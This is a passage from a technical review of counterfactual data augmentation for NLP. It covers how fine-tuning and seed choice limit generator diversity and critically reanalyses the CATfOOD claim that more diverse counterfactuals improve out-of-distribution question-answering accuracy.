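A generator fine-tuned on few pairs can produce a narrower range of edits than the tuning distribution contains. If it copies the frequencies of the edits in $n$ pairs, its expected collision probability is $C + (1-C)/n$, where $C$ is the collision probability of the tuning distribution. The increase occurs because some edits are overrepresented by chance. With four equally likely edits and ten pairs, the expected value is 0.325, or about three effective choices instead of four. Pretraining also influences a real generator's output and can raise or lower its diversity.

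Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small language models on people's answers to three opinion surveys. Before tuning, three of the models gave less varied answers than people did, with collision probabilities between 1.6 and 2.9 times the human level. The fourth model's collision probability started close to the human level, but small tuning sets raised it to 2.2 times that level on one survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. On programming problems, two models started more varied than human programmers and two less varied, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level. A generator of counterfactuals probably needs many more examples, because a survey question has only a few possible answers and a sentence can be edited in far more ways.

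Researchers can also change how they sample from a tuned generator. The usual setting is the temperature $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Here is what it does to four invented probabilities:

| Possible output | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "not" | 91% | 70% | 49% |
| Change the verb | 7% | 20% | 26% |
| Change the number | 1% | 8% | 17% |
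| Ungrammatical text | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 doubles the share of number changes but quadruples the share of ungrammatical text. Temperature acts only on probabilities, so raising it makes mistakes more likely along with rare but useful edits. In practice it is applied to one word at a time, so longer sentences have more chances for error.

Drawing more samples doesn't guarantee variety either. In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled several counterfactuals per text from Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models and often got identical outputs, which they had to remove. Some outputs were copies of the original text. These counterfactuals only had to change the model's own prediction, but duplicates would be just as useless in a training set.

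### The tuning data and the seeds

Two things limit the variety of a set of counterfactuals: the generator makes only certain edits to each seed, and it has only certain seeds to edit. If a vector $c$ represents a counterfactual and $x$ is its seed, the total variance splits accordingly:

$$\text{Var}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(c \mid x)] + \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[c \mid x]).$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(c \mid x)]$ is the average variance among counterfactuals of the same seed, and it depends mostly on the generator. The term $\text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[c \mid x])$ is the variance between the average counterfactuals of different seeds, and it depends mostly on the seeds. If every counterfactual stays within a distance $r$ of its seed, the variance within a seed can't exceed $r^2$. Minimal edits keep $r$ small, so most of the total variance has to come from the seeds, however good the generator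 is.

### Polyjuice, Tailor and AutoCAD

Wu and colleagues built Polyjuice by fine-tuning GPT-2 on 186,451 sentence pairs. The pairs include edited film reviews from Kaushik and colleagues, contrast sets, paraphrases, and similar sentences that occur naturally in other datasets. Each training text contains the original sentence, a control code that names the perturbation type, a copy of the sentence with blanks, and the words that fill the blanks. A user can supply only the sentence, or also choose the control code and where the blanks go.

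To balance the types, Wu and colleagues took at most 10,000 pairs of each type from each source. Lexical edits still make up 24% of the pairs, negation 5% and quantifiers 2%. But by the evenness formula used earlier for the SNLI edits, the nine categories in the data are equivalent to 7.5 equally common ones, so a fixed tuning dataset can evidently cover many types.

Fine-tuning reduced diversity. Self-BLEU, which is higher when outputs are more alike, rose from 0.18 for untuned GPT-2 to 0.34 for Polyjuice. But much of the untuned model's variety was useless, because it continued the first two words of each sentence with arbitrary text. Polyjuice stayed much closer to the seed sentences, with an average tree edit distance of 2.13. RoBERTa, which can only substitute words, was the least diverse of the models compared, with a self-BLEU of 0.47.

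The control codes let users get edits that the generator would otherwise seldom make. Wu and colleagues compared Polyjuice with a version of GPT-2 tuned on the same pairs without codes, and checked whether at least one of the top three outputs was the desired type of edit. For negation, the success rate rose from 5% to 47%. The version without codes had learned from the same negations, but it nearly always ranked other edits higher. For quantifiers, the rate rose only from 50% to 56%. The 50% rate without codes is surprising, because quantifier edits make up only 2% of the tuning data. The seed sentences probably explain it, since the model tends to change "two" in "two dogs are running" whatever the code.

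Adding a perturbation type to Polyjuice requires a rule that recognises it, pairs that illustrate it and another round of fine-tuning. The original fine-tuning took about eight hours on two graphics cards. A modest number of pairs can be enough, since Wu and colleagues consider 3,462 sufficient for quantifiers. Users can also choose which words to edit by placing blanks, which requires no retraining.

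Ross and colleagues' Tailor uses a more detailed set of controls. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney, 2021) lists it among the generators that rely on semantic role labels, which mark who did what to whom, when and where. A new type of counterfactual should take little extra work if someone can express it as a change of roles, such as swapping the person who acts with the person acted upon. Turning sincere praise into irony doesn't fit that description, so it would presumably need new training data. Paranjape and colleagues object that a scheme fixed in advance can't easily cover all the changes of interest in real search queries.

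AutoCAD does without edited pairs. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, start from an ordinary labelled dataset and proceed in four steps:

1. They train a classifier and select the words to which its output is most sensitive, using only examples that it classifies correctly.
2. They mask these words and fine-tune T5 to restore them from the remaining text and the label.
3. They give the tuned model the masked text with a different label, and it fills the gaps with new words.
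4. They keep the result if the classifier assigns it the new label.

In the second step, a model could ignore the label and restore the original words every time. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues add a penalty. If $z$ stands for the masked words, $x - z$ for the remaining text, $y$ for the correct label and $\hat{y}$ for any other label, the loss is

$$-\sum_t \log P(z_t \mid z_{<t},\, x-z,\, y) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{\hat{y} \ne y} \sum_t \log\big(1 - P(z_t \mid z_{<t},\, x-z,\, \hat{y})\big).$$

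The term with $\alpha$ grows when the model gives the original words a high probability under a wrong label.

AutoCAD has no list of perturbation types, so a new type requires no new rule, but users cannot request a particular type. All unmasked words stay in place, which excludes most changes of word order. Its tuning data limit it differently from Polyjuice's, because AutoCAD learns which words accompany each label in SNLI rather than how people edit. It could therefore learn to associate "nobody" with contradictions, and the filter might not catch this because the classifier learned from the same examples.

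Fine-tuning made AutoCAD's output more varied. When Wen and colleagues masked words at random, fine-tuning with the ordinary loss raised a diversity score based on three-word sequences from 0.25 to 0.33, and the label-flip rate from 24% to 32%. When they added the penalty and masked the selected words instead, the figures were 0.40 and 69%. So diversity depends on the loss function as well as the dataset.

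The tuned generator also produced better training data. BERT scored 63.0% on matched MNLI pairs after training on 20,000 SNLI pairs, and 69.7% when Wen and colleagues added one counterfactual per pair generated with AutoCAD. FlipDA, a similar system with an untuned T5, raised the score to 68.8% with ten attempts per pair. The systems also differ in their prompts and filters, but this is some evidence that tuning can help a generator more than it hurts. Wen and colleagues did not test adding an equal number of new SNLI pairs, so some of the gain over 63.0% may come from having more data.

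### Training on Polyjuice's output

Wu and colleagues ran the equal-size comparison for Polyjuice. Crowdworkers labelled the generated sentences, taking about 36 seconds per accepted inference example. Wu and colleagues then trained RoBERTa either on original examples alone or on a set of the same size that included some generated ones. Generated examples made up 2,000 of 6,000 for sentiment, 1,574 of about 21,600 for inference, and 1,911 of about 21,900 for deciding whether two questions are duplicates. The table gives the accuracies.

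| Task | Test data | Originals only | With Polyjuice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Twitter (Sentiment140) | 88.9 | 90.7 |
| Sentiment | Twitter (SemEval) | 84.8 | 86.4 |
| Sentiment | Amazon book reviews | 85.1 | 85.6 |
| Sentiment | Yelp | 90.0 | 90.1 |
| Sentiment | Experts' edits of IMDb reviews | 92.2 | 94.0 |
| Sentiment | Crowdworkers' edits of IMDb reviews | 86.5 | 89.7 |
| Inference | MNLI, matched | 86.1 | 86.0 |
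| Inference | Crowdworkers' edits of SNLI pairs | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| Inference | DNC challenge set | 54.5 | 57.7 |
| Duplicate questions | PAWS, pairs with swapped words | 37.0 | 38.7 |

The generated examples helped on Twitter posts and on most tests built from small edits, but made almost no difference on Yelp or MNLI. The 1.8-point gain on experts' IMDb edits is better evidence than the 3.2-point gain on crowdworkers' IMDb edits, because Wu and colleagues excluded the experts' edits from Polyjuice's tuning data but included edits by the same group of crowdworkers.

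Crowdworkers judged that 40% to 63% of the generated sentences, depending on the task, kept the original label, so the experiment doesn't isolate counterfactuals in the sense used here. In a pilot for inference and duplicate questions, randomly chosen outputs seemed no better than the same number of additional original examples. Wu and colleagues suspected that Polyjuice can't identify which changes matter for a task, so they searched for patterns such as prepositions and placed the blanks there. The inference and duplicate-question results in the table depend on this human guidance.

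### Retrieve-Generate-Filter

For question answering, Paranjape and colleagues used a wider range of inputs rather than a wider range of controls. Their method, Retrieve-Generate-Filter, starts with a question, a passage and an answer from Natural Questions.

1. REALM, a question-answering system that searches Wikipedia, receives the question and returns a ranked list of passages, each with a possible answer. Paranjape and colleagues keep those whose answer differs from the correct one.
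2. A T5 model fine-tuned on Natural Questions receives each new passage with its answer marked, and writes up to 15 questions that fit the answer.
3. Six reading-comprehension models answer each new question. It stays in the set if at least five of them give the intended answer.
4. For each seed, the method keeps the question that differs from the original by the fewest words.

For example, one seed question is who captains the Richmond Football Club, and the answer is Trent Cotchin. REALM also retrieves passages about Jeff Hogg, who captained the club in 1994, and Steve Morris, who captained its reserve team. The T5 model then generates questions whose answers are Hogg and Morris.

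The question generator never receives the seed question. Its output resembles the seed question because REALM retrieves passages that nearly answer that question, and because the last step selects for similarity. The retrieved passages determine what the new questions are about, so the fine-tuned generator only has to write natural questions.

To test the value of retrieval, Paranjape and colleagues also ran the same question generator on either the seed's own passage or random Wikipedia passages instead of retrieved passages. In each case they trained T5 for reading comprehension on 90,000 original examples plus about 90,000 generated ones. The table gives the percentage of T5's answers that exactly match a correct one. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the adversarial set contains questions people wrote to make a model answer incorrectly.

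| Passages for the added questions | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | BioASQ | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added questions | 70.9 | 80.3 | 13.7 | 50.6 | 35.9 | 27.0 |
| Original | 70.8 | 67.7 | 10.8 | 42.7 | 30.6 | 19.4 |
| Random | 71.1 | 74.3 | 12.9 | 45.5 | 32.6 | 23.3 |
| Retrieved | 70.2 | 79.9 | 15.4 | 53.4 | 42.9 | 28.9 |

On BioASQ, questions from the same tuned generator lowered accuracy by 5.3 points or raised it by 7.0, depending on which passages the generator was given. Incorrect questions and answers don't explain the difference, because the set generated from original passages did the most harm even though it had the smallest share of them after filtering (21%, against 25% for retrieved passages and 28% for random ones).

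The answers also come from different models. REALM supplies them for retrieved passages, while a separate model tuned on Natural Questions picks them from the original and random passages. For original passages, Paranjape and colleagues also kept the question that differed most from the seed, because this worked better than keeping the closest one. The safest conclusion is that the choice of passages and answers matters a great deal, even with a fixed question generator.

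The questions from retrieved passages were also closer to their seeds than those from original or random passages, so greater distance from the seed can't explain their success. They may cover more robust features, but Paranjape and colleagues did not measure spread or compare the type coverage of the three sets.

Generated examples had little advantage over ordinary ones when the total number of training examples stayed fixed. In a test with little biomedical data, a model trained on 1,000 BioASQ examples and 1,000 generated ones matched 26.8% of answers exactly, compared with 25.8% for a model trained on 2,000 BioASQ examples. Its F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, was lower (44.6 against 45.9).

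Paranjape and colleagues also tested training on narrower sets of edits. They sorted generated questions by whether the edit changed what the question is about (the reference) or what is asked about it (the predicate). They then measured how often a model that had answered the original question correctly also answered the edited one correctly. On generated predicate changes, the rate was 52.9% without augmentation, 59.6% after training on reference changes alone and 66.1% after training on the full set. They conclude that training on one type doesn't harm performance on another, unlike in Joshi and He's inference experiments.

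But their results on edits by human experts are less reassuring. On a contrast set for QUOREF, a reading-comprehension dataset, the rate fell from 44.9% to 40.5% with reference changes alone and to 43.1% with predicate changes alone, but rose to 48.9% with the full set. This is as expected from the argument about narrow edits, although the single-type sets were also smaller (52,000 examples against 90,000).

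### Does the tuning data set the range?

Sachdeva and colleagues were referring to Retrieve-Generate-Filter when they wrote that fine-tuning restricts diversity to "only what exists within the fine-tuning dataset". They do not test this claim. Taken literally, it is false, because a generator given a new passage produces questions about people and events that are absent from the tuning data. The claim is more plausible if it is about kinds of question or edit.

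Even then, it fits Retrieve-Generate-Filter awkwardly. Natural Questions is a collection of separate search queries, so it contains no edits for the generator to copy. A new question differs from its seed because the passage and the answer differ. The generated changes are also fairly varied. About half alter the reference, 30% alter the predicate, and 13% expand, shorten or disambiguate the question. Paranjape and colleagues give these figures as evidence that their method covers many changes that earlier systems needed special rules to make.

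Other results point to real narrowing. Only 1% of the changes are negations, probably because people seldom type negated questions into a search engine. Question types that were common in Natural Questions were also even more common among the generated questions. Paranjape and colleagues suspect this bias is one reason why adding three or four generated questions per seed brought no further benefit. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 53.4% with one question per seed, 54.1% with two and 51.8% with four.

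The tuning data therefore seem to affect how often a generator makes each kind of edit more than which kinds it can make. Wu and colleagues similarly describe Polyjuice as a model tuned on data in which some perturbations are more likely than others. They also think it is less likely to repeat what a task's dataset already contains, because they did not tune it on that task.

A direct test would compare three versions of one pretrained model: one fine-tuned on data that include a certain perturbation type, one fine-tuned on the same amount of data without that type, and one prompted but not fine-tuned. All three would edit the same seeds, and the same filter would be applied to their outputs. The results would support the claim if the version tuned without the type almost never produced it, even over many samples, while the prompted version did. Researchers should also request the type explicitly,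 since Polyjuice's negations show that a model that rarely makes an edit by default can still make it on request.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare Retrieve-Generate-Filter with prompted models, but the methods differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of fine-tuning. In particular, the last step of Retrieve-Generate-Filter keeps the question closest to the seed, so a short distance from the seed is weak evidence about what fine-tuning does.

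### When there are few seeds

The clearest evidence that seeds limit diversity comes from work on images. Ibrahim and colleagues trained generative models on chest X-rays, controlling how strongly sex predicted pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They then produced extra training images either by editing existing images into counterfactuals or by sampling new ones from scratch. Both methods used the same trained models, so the difference between them shows the effect of starting from a seed image.

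Counterfactuals worked slightly better than sampled images when every training image had labels, but worse when only 1% did. The table shows averages over three kinds of generative model and four strengths of the link between sex and disease. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, the chance (in percent) that a classifier ranks a diseased image above a healthy one.

| Images with labels | No added images | Counterfactuals | Sampled images |
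|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.2 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| 1% | 75.4 | 78.2 | 80.2 |

Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that counterfactuals performed worse than sampled images because each is only a modified version of an existing labelled image. To check, they converted the images into vectors and measured the average distance between them, their covariance, the share of images with no close neighbour, and how evenly they fell into clusters. Counterfactuals looked more realistic than sampled images, but they were less diverse, especially when labels were scarce.

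Nobody has shown that the same happens with text, but the variance formula suggests that it should, since minimal edits leave each counterfactual close to its seed. Adding new seeds can help, as can retrieving passages from outside the labelled data, but a better generator can't do much about this.

### Narrowing through instruction and preference tuning

The obvious alternative to fine-tuning a generator is to prompt a large general-purpose model, but its developers have usually fine-tuned it too, first on examples of good answers and then on people's or models' preferences between answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how this tuning affected the diversity of answers from Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released the intermediate versions. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and computed the average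 SBERT distance between answers to the same prompt. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the diversity of the base model, the version before this tuning.

| Stage | Think version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Preference tuning | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38 | 34 |

The Think version's example answers came from only two other models, whereas the Instruct version's came from a wider range of sources. Developers started the Instruct version from the Think model, which had already lost diversity, and the broader data restored a median of 40% of that loss. This agrees with Skobelev and colleagues, whose models moved towards the diversity of their tuning data whether they started above or below it. A version trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of the base model's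 diversity but gave far fewer correct answers.

Counts of word sequences can miss this kind of narrowing. On story prompts, the Think version's wording became more varied (its distinct $n$-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80), while the semantic distance between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. AutoCAD's diversity scores also count word sequences, so they may miss a similar narrowing in meaning.

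Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% remained on one set of programming problems. The equivalent check for counterfactual generators would compare diversity only among the edits that actually flip the label.

Larger models don't avoid the problem. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that larger models produce more diverse output before instruction tuning but also lose more diversity from it. Five of the six models that Sachdeva and colleagues prompted for counterfactuals had already been instruction-tuned, so their comparison is mostly between a generator tuned on search queries and generators tuned on much broader collections of tasks, not between tuned and untuned models.

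## Diversity and accuracy across generators in question answering

Sachdeva and colleagues designed CATfOOD to test whether more diverse counterfactuals improve out-of-distribution accuracy, a relationship they say no earlier work had explored. They trained RoBERTa-base on SQuAD alone, then on SQuAD plus counterfactuals from one of seven generators, and tested each resulting model on six other question-answering datasets. Six of the generators are prompted language models, and the seventh, used as the baseline, is the fine-tuned generator from Retrieve-Generate-Filter. Some of the accuracy gains are large, but the evidence that diversity caused them is weak.

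### Prompting for a new question

All seven generators start from Wikipedia passages that REALM retrieves for the seed question. For the prompted models, a T5 model writes a trial question for each passage, and Sachdeva and colleagues keep the passage whose trial question is closest to the seed question by Levenshtein distance. The language model then receives the seed's passage, question and answer as a worked example, followed by the new passage.

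GPT-JT, LLaMA, Alpaca and GPT-NeoxT worked better when they wrote the question and answer together, so they use a one-step method called Solo-QAG. Flan-T5-xxl and Flan-UL2 worked better with a two-step method, Duo-QAG, in which they write the question first and then answer it in response to a second prompt, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the passage lacks the information. With both methods, a model gets up to three attempts if its output is empty or too short.

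The prompts call for a clear question about the new passage but not for an edit of the seed question, so some of the results are only loosely related to their seeds. One seed question is about how many aircraft Britain produced in 1940, and LLaMA's version is about how much food Britain produced during the war. Other results hardly change the seed's meaning. For example, Flan-UL2 replaced a question about Lionel Messi's goal total in all competitions with one about how many goals he scored in his career, which could easily have the same answer.

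The generated examples then pass through two filters. The first uses Flan-UL2 to remove questions that can't be answered from the passage. It also removes some answerable questions, such as those about passages with several dates, and the second filter is meant to recover these. Three language models answer each rejected question, and it is restored if at least two give the intended answer. In the two-step method, this restored 90% to 95% of the rejected examples, so few were removed in the end. The three models are the same ones that generate the counterfactuals, run with different random seeds, and they may repeat the generator's mistakes. Neither filter checks that the new answer differs from the old one, so some of the examples may not be counterfactuals in the sense used here.

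### The diversity scores

Each score in the table compares a generated question with its seed. A higher Levenshtein distance means more diversity, as does a lower score on the other three metrics. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Source of questions | Size | Self-BLEU | Levenshtein | SBERT similarity | Two-way entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-Generate-Filter | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
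| GPT-JT | 6 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| LLaMA | 13 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Alpaca | 13 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| GPT-NeoxT | 20 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 11 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Flan-UL2 | 20 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Random pairs of SQuAD questions | – | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

The baseline's questions are the closest to their seeds on every measure except entailment, where Alpaca's are closer. Sachdeva and colleagues expected this because the baseline, Retrieve-Generate-Filter, is designed to keep the question nearest to the seed. The two Flan models' questions are the furthest from their seeds.

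Sachdeva and colleagues use the random pairs as an upper bound on diversity. Except for the entailment score, which fails on these pairs, the measures rate a question as most diverse when it is unrelated to its seed. Such a question is simply another training question. If accuracy kept rising with distance from the seed, it would be better to add unrelated questions than to make counterfactuals.

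### Accuracy by dataset

The next table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match a correct one, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the average gain over the model trained on SQuAD alone, across the six other datasets. "Hard examples" means the baseline with an extra filter that Sachdeva and colleagues added. The filter sorts examples by a model's confidence in the correct answer during training and keeps the 75% that are hardest to learn.

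| Added counterfactuals | SQuAD | SQuAD-Adversarial | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | NewsQA | BioASQ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 66.6 | 41.3 | 48.2 | 43.2 | 41.4 | 48.8 | – |
| Retrieve-Generate-Filter | 85.5 | 66.4 | 43.0 | 52.7 | 44.3 | 42.1 | 48.5 | 1.24 |
| The same, hard examples | 85.2 | 65.7 | 45.4 | 52.5 | 46.1 | 43.3 | 49.3 | 2.14 |
| GPT-JT | 84.7 | 67.2 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 47.1 | 42.1 | 52.6 | 3.02 |
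| LLaMA | 84.9 | 67.6 | 48.1 | 51.7 | 48.8 | 42.4 | 51.7 | 3.45 |
| Alpaca | 85.4 | 66.6 | 41.8 | 51.9 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 49.6 | 1.27 |
| GPT-NeoxT | 84.8 | 68.1 | 47.0 | 53.1 | 47.8 | 42.0 | 53.2 | 3.61 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 85.4 | 67.2 | 42.9 | 53.5 | 48.1 | 42.7 | 49.3 | 2.36 |
| Flan-UL2 | 85.4 | 68.1 | 45.4 | 53.7 | 48.9 | 43.0 | 51.3 | 3.48 |

Every set of counterfactuals raised average accuracy on the other datasets without lowering it on SQuAD. The largest single gain was 6.9 points on TriviaQA, from LLaMA's counterfactuals. On five of the six datasets, a prompted model supplied the best training data.

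The exception is NewsQA, where the baseline's hard examples did better than Flan-UL2's (43.3% against 43.0%). Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that NewsQA questions require readers to combine several sentences, and that models given simpler SQuAD questions as examples might not write such questions. But the difference is small, none of the generators helped much on NewsQA, and Flan-UL2 was ahead by a tenth of a point on F1.

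The result on Natural Questions is more informative because the baseline's question generator had learned from that dataset, so it was not really new to the baseline. Even so, the baseline gained only 1.1 points, less than any prompted model. Learning to write questions in the style of the test data evidently did not make up for the baseline's other weaknesses.

Sachdeva and colleagues also studied calibration, or how well a model's confidence indicates whether its answer is right. For each task model, they trained a simple second classifier on 500 examples to predict whether an answer was correct. Using only the task model's confidence, this classifier was about four percentage points more accurate on average, and up to eight points on TriviaQA, when the task model had trained on counterfactuals. When it also used scores for the importance of each word, accuracy rose on four datasets and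 fell slightly on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They report a perfect correlation between diversity and the calibration gain in two settings. However, they give calibration results for only four of the seven sets of counterfactuals, and four items have just 24 possible orders, so a perfect match is not very surprising.

### Seven data points

A preprint version of CATfOOD reports Spearman correlations between diversity and accuracy gain, which compare how the generators rank on a diversity score with how they rank on average gain. The coefficients are −0.52 for self-BLEU, −0.58 for SBERT similarity, −0.59 for two-way entailment and +0.49 for Levenshtein distance. All four indicate that more diverse generators tended to give larger gains. Sachdeva and colleagues call the correlation strong and conclude that diverse counterfactuals help the task model learn robust features, but they do not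 report a significance test. The abstract of the published version also says that the improvements correlate with diversity.

Ranking the seven sets in the two tables above reproduces all four coefficients, so each is calculated from seven data points. With that sample size, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. These correlations, between 0.49 and 0.59, have p-values of roughly 0.16 to 0.26. Together they provide little more evidence than one would, because the diversity measures rank the sets similarly. All four measures rank the Flan models among the most diverse and the baseline last or second to last.

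The correlations also depend heavily on the baseline. The table below shows the correlations without the baseline, and then with F1 instead of exact matches. Signs are reversed so that a positive number always means more diversity goes with a larger gain. The last column ranks the generators by number of parameters instead.

| Gain measured by | Generators | Self-BLEU | Levenshtein | SBERT | Entailment | Generator size |
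|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | All seven | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Exact match | Six prompted | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| F1 | All seven | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| F1 | Six prompted | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The F1 results fit the diversity hypothesis better, although none of their correlations with diversity reach 0.79 either. But in every row, generator size predicts the gain better than any diversity score does. This doesn't prove that size causes the gain, since it is also a correlation over seven points, and larger generators tended to produce more distant questions. Still, the data support using a larger generator at least as much as using a more diverse one. Sachdeva and colleagues remark that their larger models performed best, probably because they generate better text.

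### Generators that differ in only a few ways

Comparing particular pairs of generators is more informative than the rankings. Alpaca is LLaMA fine-tuned further on examples of instructions and answers, so the two have the same size and pretraining. Their self-BLEU, Levenshtein and SBERT scores differ by at most 0.02. Yet LLaMA's counterfactuals raised accuracy by 3.45 points and Alpaca's by 1.27, a gap almost as large as the one between the best and worst of the seven generators. These three measures did not detect whatever made Alpaca's questions much less useful. Only the entailment score, 0.55 for Alpaca and 0.51 for LLaMA, differs in the direction expected from their accuracy gains.

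The two Flan models have nearly identical diversity scores, but the larger one gained 1.1 points more. LLaMA and Flan-UL2 have very different diversity scores but almost the same gain (3.45 and 3.48).

The two-step method yielded about 70,000 usable examples and the one-step method about 50,000. The Flan models therefore produced more data, as well as having the highest diversity, but did no better on exact matches than LLaMA and GPT-NeoxT.

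The generators also differ in error rate, which matters most for the baseline. Sachdeva and colleagues had a graduate student check whether each sampled question was answerable from its passage and had the correct answer. About 20% of the baseline's examples failed, compared with under 5% for the best prompted models. A task model could learn less from the baseline's set because more of it is wrong. But errors can't be the whole explanation, because Paranjape and colleagues' own Retrieve-Generate-Filter set raised accuracy on BioASQ by seven points despite an error rate of about 25%.

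In CATfOOD the same method left BioASQ accuracy almost unchanged. The experiments used different training data and task models, and the baseline in CATfOOD also had a smaller generator. Paranjape and colleagues had used a T5 model with three billion parameters, but Sachdeva and colleagues lacked the computing power for it and used one with 770 million. The least diverse generator in the correlation is therefore also the smallest, and it made many errors. Example selection also had a large effect, since filtering for hard examples raised the baseline's gain by 0.9 points with the same generator.

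### The best generator depends on the test data

Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that no generator is best for every dataset, and that less diverse counterfactuals may suit some datasets better. LLaMA's counterfactuals were the best for TriviaQA, GPT-NeoxT's for BioASQ, and Flan-UL2's for the adversarial version of SQuAD, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The researchers attribute GPT-NeoxT's success on BioASQ to its pretraining, which included nearly five million biomedical publications, and recommend choosing a generator or retrieval system with knowledge of the target domain.

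This conclusion is hard to reconcile with a general effect of diversity. When diversity is measured by SBERT similarity, its correlation with accuracy is between 0.51 and 0.69 on four of the datasets, but 0.25 on BioASQ and −0.04 on TriviaQA. The choice of generator also matters most on TriviaQA, where the best and worst differ by 6.3 points. Six test sets are too few to average out such differences, so leaving out one dataset can change the overall results. Without TriviaQA, the four correlations for exact matches would rise to between 0.65 and 0.74. Without BioASQ, Flan-UL2 would replace GPT-NeoxT as the best generator overall.

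The top three generators in CATfOOD are also within 0.16 points of one another. Paranjape and colleagues estimated that random variation between training runs moves F1 by about half a point in their experiments. Averaging over three runs and six datasets reduces this noise, but the order of the top three is still uncertain, and a Spearman correlation does not account for that.

A knowledgeable generator could help through the content of its questions, even if its edits are no more varied. GPT-NeoxT might write better medical questions because it was trained on more medical text. That would be a good reason to use it for BioASQ, but it has little to do with how much the questions differ from their seeds.

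### Varying the distance with one generator

CATfOOD varies the generator and the distance from the seed together, but an earlier experiment by Paranjape and colleagues varied only the distance. They divided one generator's output into three groups by the number of words that differed between each new question and its seed, then trained a task model on 167,000 questions from each group. The table shows how often a model that had answered the seed question correctly also answered the generated question correctly. The columns group test questions by distance from their seeds.

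| Training questions | 1–4 words | 5–10 words | More than 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 words from the seed | 71.0 | 67.6 | 64.8 |
| 5–10 words | 68.9 | 69.0 | 63.9 |
| More than 10 words | 65.8 | 66.3 | 65.3 |
| All distances | 72.3 | 67.8 | 65.1 |

Compared with training on the questions closest to the seed, training on the most distant ones raised scores on distant test questions by only half a point and lowered scores on close test questions by more than five. Training on a mixture of distances gave the best average. Distance from the seed was therefore not an advantage in itself, although variety in distance may have been. The test questions came from the same generator as the training questions, so the experiment measures robustness to edits, not accuracy on another dataset.

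Evidence from other datasets supports this. As the previous section described, questions generated from random or original passages are further from their seeds than those from retrieved passages, and they lowered accuracy out of domain. The effect was milder when the task model had to find the passages itself, but the closest questions still helped most. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 26.8% to 32.3% with questions from retrieved passages, compared with 29.9% for random passages and 27.0% for the original ones. Accuracy therefore can't rise steadily with distance. At most, somewhat more distance helps within a certain range, and CATfOOD's generators might lie within it.

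Sachdeva and colleagues attribute their result to diverse counterfactuals covering more of the input space, but none of their four scores measures this spread. The chest X-ray study by Ibrahim and colleagues did measure it, and linked more spread to better classifiers when labels were scarce. A comparable test for question answering would select sets of counterfactuals from one generator, matched in size, accuracy and average distance from their seeds but differing in spread.

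### Later work with smaller edits

A more recent experiment found gains from edits that stay much closer to the original. *COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) used counterfactuals for distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each passage as little as possible so that it supported a different answer to the same question, such as another person's name. The method kept a counterfactual only if the teacher tended to give the new answer and relied on the edited passage to do so.

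The experiment compared training sets of equal size, from 16 to 256 examples, which contained either only original examples or half originals and half counterfactuals. The students were trained on Natural Questions and tested on three other datasets. Counterfactuals raised the average F1 score from 53.4 to 54.5 for T5 students and from 57.1 to 57.8 for Qwen2.5 students. With only 16 examples, they lowered the Qwen2.5 score on all three datasets. The comparison somewhat favours counterfactuals, because the original examples were those the teacher was least sure about, and Kehelella and Dutta found such examples to be poor material for distillation. Still, the average scores improved even though the counterfactuals stayed close to their seed examples.

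Their theoretical analysis treats distance and coverage as separate quantities. Consider the passages for which the teacher finds the old and new answers equally likely. These form a boundary, and the student has a boundary of its own. If no edit moves a passage by more than $\alpha$, and every point on either boundary lies within $\varepsilon$ of a place where one of the training pairs crosses it, then the largest gap between the two boundaries satisfies

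$$d_H(\mathcal{M}_t, \mathcal{M}_s) \le \alpha + \varepsilon.$$

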